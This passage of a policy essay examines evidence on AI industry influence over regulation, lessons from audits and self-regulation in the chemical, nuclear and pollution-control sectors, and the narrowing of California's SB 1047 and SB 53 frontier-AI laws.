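| Academic capture | Fund research or supply the computing power it needs | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts or release only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Win deference as experts or celebrities | 7 |
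| Media capture | Pay for sponsored content and co-host media events | 7 |

These counts show that most of the experts thought agenda-setting was important, but they don't show that it changes more laws than lobbying does. The method also favors channels that outsiders can see. For example, deliberate delay inside standards bodies, which few people outside those bodies would notice, came up in only one interview.

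The experts' examples of agenda-setting included Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments. One think-tank executive thought such announcements essentially set the agenda for regulation. This opinion is closer to the displacement claim than anything in the opinion polls, because it comes from someone who watches legislators at work. But companies can set the agenda for good laws as well as bad ones. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial, and most of the people they interviewed did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

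### Counting capture in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorts the industry's tactics into 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to hyping the technology. One of them, "ethics washing", closely resembles safety-washing and covers companies that pose as guardians of ethics or safety without doing anything meaningful. The team searched 100 news articles for the mechanisms and found 249 instances.

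The team drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection deliberately limited to regulation and industry narratives, which researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act.

| | 25 shared articles | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---:|---:|
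| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles that mention lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles that mention a revolving door | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with no mechanism | 0% | 15% |

Lobbying appears in about 12 per cent of articles when the two samples are pooled, but that figure isn't representative of either one. The Reuters sample is the better guide to ordinary news coverage, though it reflects what Reuters considers newsworthy. Neither sample can include private meetings that no reporter hears about.

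Two people labelled each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one mechanism for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped labels they could not agree on. Exact matches are hard to achieve with 27 options, but the complete mismatches suggest that the categories leave a lot to the reader's judgement.

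Some of the categories also stretch the word "capture". Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most common group of mechanisms was "elusion of law", mainly cases in which companies ignored or misread existing laws on competition, privacy, copyright or labour. A company that trains a model on pirated books may have broken the law, but under Carpenter and Moss's definition this would count as capture only if the industry had persuaded officials not to enforce the rules.

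Birhane and colleagues say that they do not measure how much capture occurs and that their results do not show how the mechanisms affect regulation. Yet they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, and their summary describes the industry's control of regulation as a significant threat to the rule of law. They may be right, but a count of 249 instances can't show that the threat is this serious.

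The arguments they recorded are more useful for judging whether safety measures displace law. The most common, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the 100 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. Offers of self-regulation were among the less common arguments; in this coverage, at least, companies and their allies criticized rules as burdensome far more often than they proposed their own pledges as a substitute.

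### What companies tell officials

American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they issue a rule. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued that well-resourced firms can gain control at this stage through the sheer volume of technical information they submit, which she calls information capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of it in the 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. The researchers kept 2,664 substantive comments, mostly by dropping anything shorter than two pages, and used a language model to extract the sources each one cited.

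Businesses sent more of these comments than any other group but supported them with less evidence. Comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Groups outside industry also cited their own work. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made 55 per cent of all self-citations, and these were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

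This is evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with research, but it doesn't rule out information capture. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so some of the industry's evidence comes through them instead. Counting citations also misses information that only developers have. A page describing how an unreleased model behaved in testing might cite nothing and still influence an official more than 30 journal articles would.

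Tran and colleagues could not measure the effect on regulators because many of the proposals have not led to a rule. Research on other federal rules has had mixed results. Some studies that Tran and colleagues review found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. When agencies cited comments from well-resourced groups, they often did so to reject the comments.

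*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. It identified three beliefs that industry witnesses promoted and senators shared: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must lead it for the sake of the country's values.

Senators sometimes repeated witnesses' claims without the caveats. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". He also dismissed a pause in development, saying it would not happen, although two of the experts who testified had signed a letter calling for one.

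It is harder to show that senators got these beliefs from the industry. Leach quotes William Dally of the chip-maker Nvidia and then Senator Cory Booker, both describing AI as a genie out of the bottle. But Booker used the image at the first hearing, before Dally used it at the third. Politicians and executives may have been repeating what many people were saying in 2023.

Leach also overstates the industry's dominance of the hearings. In the main text, Leach counts ten of 16 participants as industry representatives, but the appendix lists 21 witnesses and classifies only eight solely as industry. Three of those eight ran smaller firms and appeared at a hearing on election deepfakes. The last hearing featured critics who had worked in the industry. One person coded all the testimony, and the study does not trace any belief expressed at a hearing to the text of a bill.

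### Money

Federal disclosures give firmer numbers on lobbying spending. The table's third-quarter 2025 figures for five large technology companies come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Its second-quarter 2026 figures for Anthropic and OpenAI come from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) and from Quartz (2026).

| Company | Quarter | Federal lobbying |
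|---|---|---:|
| Meta | July–September 2025 | $5.8 million |
| Amazon | July–September 2025 | $4.4 million |
| Google | July–September 2025 | $3.6 million |
| Apple | July–September 2025 | $2.5 million |
| Microsoft | July–September 2025 | $2.0 million |
| Anthropic | April–June 2026 | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | April–June 2026 | $1.2 million |

The two younger companies are catching up. Their combined spending roughly doubled in a year, and Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) had already reported record spending by both in the previous quarter. But they spent about as much in the first half of 2026 as Meta had spent in one quarter. The $3.17 million they spent in the second quarter is also less than the likely cost of the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

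These totals cover everything a company lobbies on, which for Meta or Amazon includes taxes, trade and online privacy. Lobbyists received almost $130 million in 2025 for AI-related work alone, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Wei and colleagues cite an advocacy group's finding that industry had hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.

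AI companies can spend much more on elections than on lobbying. Meta set aside $65 million to elect state officials friendly to AI in 2026, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which cites the New York Times. That is 11 times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the quarter shown above. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back a political action committee (a group that raises money to influence elections) that has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies the industry favors. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026) puts the total money in the fight over AI rules at hundreds of millions of dollars. Supporters of stricter laws can fund candidates too, so a study of the effects of election spending would have to compare both sides' spending in the same races.

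Political spending can influence policy without changing who wins elections. In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views and oppose those who threatened America's technological future. An expert in Wei and colleagues' study said that many elected officials took this to mean that the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI. If a legislator dropped a bill in response to such an announcement, spending records would not show it.

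The records also don't show whether a company supported or opposed a bill. A firm that spends $1 million supporting a strict safety bill reports the same amount as one that spends $1 million opposing it.

### People

People move between government and AI companies in both directions. Birhane and colleagues found ten revolving-door cases in the 100 articles they studied: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four cases the officials held a stake in a company while in public office, which is a much clearer conflict of interest than taking a job there afterwards.

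Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, took a role at the start-up Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. This is a common example of capture, but not of large companies writing rules against newcomers, because Mistral was itself a newcomer.

The top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. An expert in Wei and colleagues' study pointed out that Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. The aide's move may explain the extra seat, though Microsoft was also one of the largest companies in the field.

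Companies sometimes also pay for expertise inside government, including technically trained staff in congressional offices. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that such staff made an office at least somewhat less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. This may be because of industry influence, or because the staff know which proposals would not work.

The experts disagreed about whether the revolving door was already a problem in 2024, but several expected it to become one because so few people understood the subject. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, illustrates how small the pool of experts is. It lists 18 writers and advisers, and its notes record that six had changed jobs or affiliations since doing the work. Two had joined Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker, and one each had gone to Anthropic, OpenAI, California's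 Office of Emergency Services and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. Kevin Wei, who led the interview study on capture, was also one of the report's writers.

This doesn't show that anyone captured the report, which recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The usual worry is that people who hope for a job at a developer might soften their advice beforehand. A researcher could look for this by comparing what policy experts wrote before they joined a company with the work of similar experts who never did. If the future employees had not been more lenient, the worry would be much weaker. If they had been, the reason could also be that companies hire people who already agree with them.

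### Weaker rules or fewer rivals

There is better evidence that AI companies try to weaken rules than that they seek rules to shut out competitors. Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none at all. One described efforts to broaden the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise its computing threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. Another said companies wanted to shift duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that deploy them. A congressional staffer reported that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose models.

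Only three interviews touched on using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those experts doubted it was happening. One thought developers had no reason to seek regulatory barriers because they had yet to turn their products into a successful business. That was a fair point in early 2024 but no longer holds. The other argued that regulatory barriers hardly matter next to training runs that cost a billion dollars. This argument is still persuasive about anyone hoping to build a frontier model, but much less so about a small firm that sells cheaper models and would have to pay for the same audit.

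The same former congressional staffer described how a large company might raise its rivals' costs by asking for a law that requires what it already does. The company would spend little on compliance, while competitors would have to catch up. Laws based on existing safety frameworks could have this effect regardless of intent.

The case for this kind of capture still rests mostly on arguments about incentives. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the "Baptists" in Yandle's theory, people whose sincere concern could serve companies that want favorable rules. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that powerful incumbents could exploit safety rules for economic or political advantage. Dickinson reports that Metcalf gives three reasons why AI is especially prone to capture: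 the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

Those conditions exist, but they don't make one kind of capture more likely than the other. An agency that depends on developers for its knowledge could end up with tests that are too easy, or with tests that only the largest developers can afford to run.

By contrast, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, although large ones have often used existing rules to their advantage. Altman told the Senate that a new law should not hold back smaller companies, open-source models or researchers working at a smaller scale. Leach treats this as an appeal to the American dream by a company that had little interest in protecting small firms.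 But Altman was publicly asking for an exemption that a company trying to crush start-ups would oppose, though he may have asked for something else in private. Wei and colleagues report that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public, which again suggests that they prefer weaker rules.

Other industries also have an interest in how AI is regulated. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* predicts that universities, health care, finance, law and the media will lobby too, because AI threatens their business. At the Senate hearing on journalism, three of the four witnesses represented media companies or their trade associations. A rule that burdens AI developers might therefore benefit another industry rather than the public.

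### From influence to capture

Like Carpenter and Moss, Wei and colleagues count influence as capture only if the resulting policy goes against the public interest. The experts they interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation when asked what that interest was. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. An exemption for open-source models could look like capture to someone whose priority is preventing misuse and like good policy to someone who wants more competition, even if they agree on what the companies did.

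Officials need to know things that only companies can tell them, so shutting companies out would not solve the problem. A former congressional staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave the committee helpful information, mixed with points that suited their employer. A committee can separate the two only if it has its own expertise, so Wei and colleagues recommend building up expertise in government and civil society, with funding from outside the industry.

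A stronger study would need to test the models that a rule change exempts, as the dispute over the EU's computing threshold shows. Suppose a company asks for a threshold ten times higher and legislators agree. If earlier drafts had the lower figure and nobody else wanted the change, the company probably influenced the law. Lobbying records can't show whether it captured the law, because that depends on the models between the two thresholds. If those models are mostly harmless products of small firms, the change spared the firms a pointless expense. If they include models that could help someone build a weapon, the change defeated the purpose of the rule.

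## What other industries show about self-regulation and audits

Older industries have years of measurements, which AI still lacks, of what firms did after they promised to police themselves or hired an auditor. Factories report the toxic chemicals they release, and an inspector who doubts a reading can take another sample. Researchers have used such records to compare firms that promised to police themselves with firms that made no such promise. In one Indian state, researchers also changed the auditing system for randomly chosen factories and measured the results.

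### Responsible Care

An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the American industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Nash writes in a US National Academies book that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

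The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limit on pollution. They required a company to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", and it could meet this requirement by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member for persistent violations but had never done so.

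King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether membership made companies cleaner. They used the US government's public register of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, which also covers three years before the programme took effect. Their sample had 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Since a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, they weighted the releases by toxicity:

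$$E_i = \sum_c \frac{e_{ic}}{q_c}$$

Here $e_{ic}$ is the number of pounds of chemical $c$ that plant $i$ released, and $q_c$ is the smallest accidental spill of that chemical that a company must report. The threshold is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. King and Lenox then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its industry. They classified a plant as dirty for its kind if it released more than predicted.

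Companies in the programme tended to be larger and better known than non-members, and to pollute more relative to similar companies. Dirty companies usually improved faster than clean ones, perhaps because they still had cheap improvements to make. Yet members improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the comparison relied on companies that joined or left after 1990, but there were few of those. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to say that the programme made members worse, but they are more confident that it did not make them improve faster than non-members.

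The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Responsible Care members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members' improvement sped up, so it would be a mistake to credit the program just because its members improved a lot. A similar mistake is easy to make with AI companies, whose safety practices have also developed since they published their frameworks.

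The study's models explain very little of the variation in how fast companies improved, partly because emissions tend to drop suddenly when a plant installs new equipment. Members may also have reported their releases more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The programme may also have reduced accidents, which the study did not measure.

King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen", because outsiders could no longer tell careful companies from careless ones by how they responded to criticism. Lenox (2004) argues in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that each company is tempted to leave the effort to others, because the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Bad performers have a reason to join for the reputation, and members have a reason to do less than they promised.

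The industry replied in 2002 that a modernised management system had since replaced the programme's old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification (quoted in Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*). Basta, in the trade publication *Chemical Processing*, called the industry programme's move to mandatory compliance and auditing remarkable. King himself, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping the programme achieve its promise.

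These accounts show that the programme acquired outside checks, but not how much cleaner the checks made its members. King and Lenox's data can't settle that because they end before the checks began. Research on another certificate gives some reason for caution. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) found that firms in China with International Organization for Standardization (ISO) certificates chose how far to comply based on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and what penalties they might impose. Firms with the same certificate could therefore behave quite differently.

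### Promises under surveillance

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when companies that promise to police themselves do it. They studied whether such promises led to better compliance at American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when the plants had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

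Surveillance and threats thus had different effects. A plausible explanation is that managers who volunteer while inspectors are around have some interest in doing the job well, while those who sign to escape a penalty may have little reason to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

In the forestalling model, a stronger threat of legislation leads firms to offer a better voluntary measure. If threats of legislation work like the threats that Short and Toffel studied, the same pressure could also make firms less likely to deliver it. Legislators who accept a pledge in place of a law would then most need inspectors where they had pushed hardest for the pledge. The analogy is loose, because a plant facing a fine for a past violation differs from an industry facing a new law.

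### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on audits comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. From 1996, a court order required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. Auditors needed relevant degrees, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

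Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for a random half of the 473 plants that had to have audits in two regions. The other half kept the old system. The trial lasted two years and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor 45,000 rupees (about $900), whatever the auditor reported.
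- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeated ones earned more, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the old system, plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for soot and other particles from boilers, with 73 per cent supposedly just under it. When the college engineers measured the same plants, they found that 59 per cent were over the limit.

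The next table covers all the pollutants. The percentages for the new system come from combining the trial's estimates, so they are approximate.

| Readings within the legal limit | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---:|---:|
| According to the auditor | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the repeat test | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

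The changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the plant was not paying it, so the drop was not simply a result of better auditors replacing worse ones.

The plants with assigned auditors also cut their pollution, which about six months after the last audits was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. This estimate is much less certain than the one for false reports, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.4. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which were still over the limit afterwards.

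This is because the regulator was much more likely to act on large violations than small ones. Plants that exceeded a limit by less than half faced a closure warning or the loss of their electricity in under 10 per cent of cases, compared with over 70 per cent for plants at more than ten times the limit. Honest audits changed what a plant did mainly where a bad result was likely to lead the regulator to act.

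Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much each one contributed. Auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, although that comparison was not randomised. The changes also offset each other's weaknesses. Without repeat tests, auditors could take the higher pay and still report inaccurately, and repeat tests alone would leave them wanting to please whoever might rehire them.

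The new system cost about $1,300 more per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively put its benefits at $7,300. They warn that the results might fade over time if auditors began to collude with the engineers who check them. They also knew of no market in which anyone other than the audited firm hired the auditor.

### Nuclear operators and brokers

American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. INPO inspects its members' plants and grades how well they are run. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because a serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all the utilities. Each utility therefore had a strong interest in how well the others ran their reactors.

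Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox compare it with Responsible Care and draw on Rees to explain the difference. INPO had fewer members than Responsible Care, and government regulation limited economic competition between them. It also had what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a troubled plant. The commission could then do its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

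This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial. There was no group of American reactors outside INPO to compare with its members, and the commission tightened its own rules after the same accident. Some of the improvement that Rees credits to INPO may have come from those rules, or from utilities becoming more careful on their own after seeing what Three Mile Island cost its owner.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) has more formal power than INPO. It writes rules for American brokerages and can fine them or bar people from the business. The brokerages fund it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. Firms that sell securities to the American public generally have to join, so a brokerage can't avoid FINRA's rules by resigning.

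FINRA's powers also cover investment bankers who advise companies on mergers. In *The Self-Regulation of Investment Bankers* (2014), the legal scholar Andrew Tuch found that FINRA rarely disciplined them for how they treated those clients and concentrated on brokers who serve ordinary investors. Few disciplinary cases could mean that the bankers behaved well, or that large companies with their own lawyers need less protection. But a body with strong powers can evidently do very little enforcement in an important part of the industry it oversees. Supporters of an AI standards body modelled on FINRA would have to ensure that it did not focus on consumer complaints and neglect rare but catastrophic risks.

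### A privacy law and the firms it favored

None of these studies measured whether safeguards gave large firms an advantage over small ones. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, measured this for the European Union's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018. It tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics.

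One week after the law took effect, websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, which raised the relative concentration of the market by 17 per cent. Google and Facebook gained market share. The overall changes in supplier use and concentration had faded by the end of 2018, but the law's effect persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

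Economists usually look for this effect in the cost of compliance, as in the earlier example of a $5 million audit that ruins a small developer. Here, much of the effect came from customers' choices. A website worried about its own liability could reduce its risk by using fewer suppliers and keeping the best-known ones. A bank worried about liability for an AI model might likewise choose OpenAI over a start-up, even if the start-up had passed the same audit. This could happen even if the law was not intended to favor large firms. The effect later faded, which is a reason not to judge such a law by its first few weeks.

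If a common fund pays for audits, as in the Gujarat system, it could reduce the burden on small firms by charging each firm in proportion to its revenue. Suppose four developers earn $10 billion a year each, six earn $50 million each, and every audit costs $5 million. The fund needs $50 million, or about 0.12 per cent of their combined revenue. Each small developer pays about $62,000 instead of $5 million, and each large one pays about $12.4 million.

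### Five conditions and how AI meets them

Safeguards changed what firms did in some of these cases and not in others. Five conditions account for much of the difference.

| Condition | Present | Missing or weak |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can measure whether the firm did its duty | Gujarat's pollution limits | Responsible Care's management practices |
| The firm neither chooses nor pays its auditor | Gujarat's trial system | Gujarat's old system |
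| The firm expects a penalty for failure | Gujarat's dirtiest plants; INPO | Gujarat's plants just over the limit; Responsible Care |
| Results reach someone who can act on them | INPO's reports to the regulator | Responsible Care's yearly self-assessments |
| A disaster at one firm would hurt the others | INPO | Responsible Care, where mainly reputation was at stake |

The evidence for independent auditors is the strongest, because Duflo and colleagues changed the auditing arrangements at random while the pollution limits and penalties stayed the same. The evidence for the other conditions comes from comparisons between industries that differ in many ways, or between plants that differ in how much they pollute. No case shows that all five conditions are necessary. Gujarat's factories responded to honest audits even though they did not depend on one another as nuclear utilities do.

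AI is most likely to fail the condition that duties be measurable. Outsiders can check whether a company ran a promised test before a release or reported an incident on time, but they can't measure the risk of catastrophe the way an engineer measures soot. Safety benchmarks that claim to test the same quality often disagree. Regulators may therefore settle for checking that a company has the right procedures, as Responsible Care did. Anthropic's goal of launching security research projects has the same weakness, because it requires no particular results.

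Immature tests also make it harder to check the auditors. In Gujarat, a large gap between two readings from the same chimney suggested that someone had made a mistake or lied. But if two evaluators disagree about whether a model can help to build a weapon, both may have worked honestly with different methods. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a regulator could have a developer train a known flaw into a copy of a model and see whether an auditor finds it. This would test the auditor without anyone needing to know how risky the real model is, though an auditor who is good at finding planted flaws might still miss natural ones.

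Assigning auditors would be harder for frontier AI. In the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms worked in the two Gujarat regions, whereas only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model in depth, and they need the developers' cooperation to do it. An evaluator that offends one of five leading developers could lose a fifth of its potential work, along with access to that developer's models. Paying evaluators from a common fund would end their dependence on developers' fees, but they would still depend on developers for access unless a law guaranteed it.

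Duflo and colleagues note that auditors have more reason to protect their reputation when there are few of them, even if the firms they audit pay them. They add that recent American history suggests reputation is not enough without oversight, however concentrated the market is. METR's review of Anthropic shows that an outside evaluator can publicly contradict a leading developer, but a single review can't show how often evaluators would do so if it put their next contract at risk.

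Self-regulation by AI developers currently relies heavily on the threat to their reputations, which did little for Responsible Care. Governments can impose harsher penalties, but the US order against two Anthropic models in June 2026 was largely unexplained, so other developers did not learn from it what to avoid. Gujarat's regulator penalised plants often enough that their operators knew what to expect after a very bad reading. About a tenth of the plants in the study had had their water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before it began. Audit duties in the new AI laws will need similarly predictable penalties to have a similar effect.

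Disclosure should be easier because it requires no scientific advance. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because American law already made companies report their toxic releases, whether or not they had joined the program. No comparable register exists for dangerous capabilities or security failures at AI companies. Some of that information would help attackers and has to stay secret, but INPO could share its findings with a regulator without publishing them. A government could likewise read the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's review without making it public.

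The last condition, shared exposure to disaster, only partly holds for AI companies. A catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably bring strict rules for all of them, but a smaller failure can benefit a rival. When customers lost access to Anthropic's models in June, they could turn to OpenAI's. American nuclear utilities mostly had their own local customers, so they had little to gain from a neighbour's shutdown and could help each other improve without losing business. AI developers compete for the same buyers and researchers. Competition law also often limits the penalties that members of an industry can agree to impose on one another, as King and Lenox point out for the chemical industry, so an AI industry body that found a dangerous member would probably have to report it to a regulator.

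## Binding laws in US states and the European Union

California's law on catastrophic risks from frontier models took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois follow in January 2027. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules since August 2026. All of these laws build on the safety frameworks that developers first wrote voluntarily. Under the state laws, companies can be punished for breaking their safety commitments, but they still decide most of what they commit to.

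### SB 1047 and the veto

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. The bill would have required their developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to have an independent audit every year. It would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, and let the state's Attorney General ask a court to intervene.

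OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry. Newsom himself said that the bill singled out the largest models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. But a year later he signed a law that had the same computing threshold and also exempted companies with lower revenue, so model size was probably not his decisive objection.

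### How SB 53 shrank

Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, based on their report. The bill became narrower still in the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes, which the committee says were meant "to address opposition concerns".

| Provision | Earlier version | Final version |
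|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Changing who is covered | Attorney General could do it | A state department makes yearly recommendations to the legislature |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
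| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |

Anthropic supported the bill. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and three other business associations opposed it unless the legislature amended it. OpenAI's position is less clear. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, reports that the company lobbied against the bill, whereas *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose it. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI sent Newsom a public letter in August 2025 asking for fewer state-level requirements, which a company can do without formally opposing a bill.

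This is better evidence of industry influence than lobbying totals, because the committee connects the objections to specific changes in the text. Whether it amounts to capture depends on the change. Raising the revenue threshold spared companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, whereas a large developer trying to burden smaller rivals would want them covered. The lower fine and the missing audits mainly benefited the largest companies, which fits corrosive capture, though showing capture would also require evidence that the public was worse off. An audit would have come late anyway, since it was not due until 2030.

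### What SB 53 can compel

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its full duties to any "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The duty to comply makes the framework enforceable. If a framework says that the company will run a certain test before release, and the company skips the test, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

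The law lists ten topics for the framework, including thresholds, outside evaluators, security and the risks of internal use, but it sets no standard for any of them. According to the committee, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. A company can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody outside the company has to approve the change or hear about it beforehand.

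Some duties do not depend on what the company has promised. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it deploys a new model. If this rule had applied to Google in March 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had been above the computing threshold, Google would probably have broken the law by publishing the model card three weeks after releasing the model. The law exempts giving a model to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it, but that exemption would be hard to apply to an "experimental" version open to the general public.

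The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a framework. This ban is the closest any of these American laws comes to prohibiting safety-washing. It does not cover statements that a company made in good faith and had reasonable grounds for under the circumstances, so an honest overestimate of a safeguard may be legal. It is unclear whether a court would call a true but selective statement misleading.

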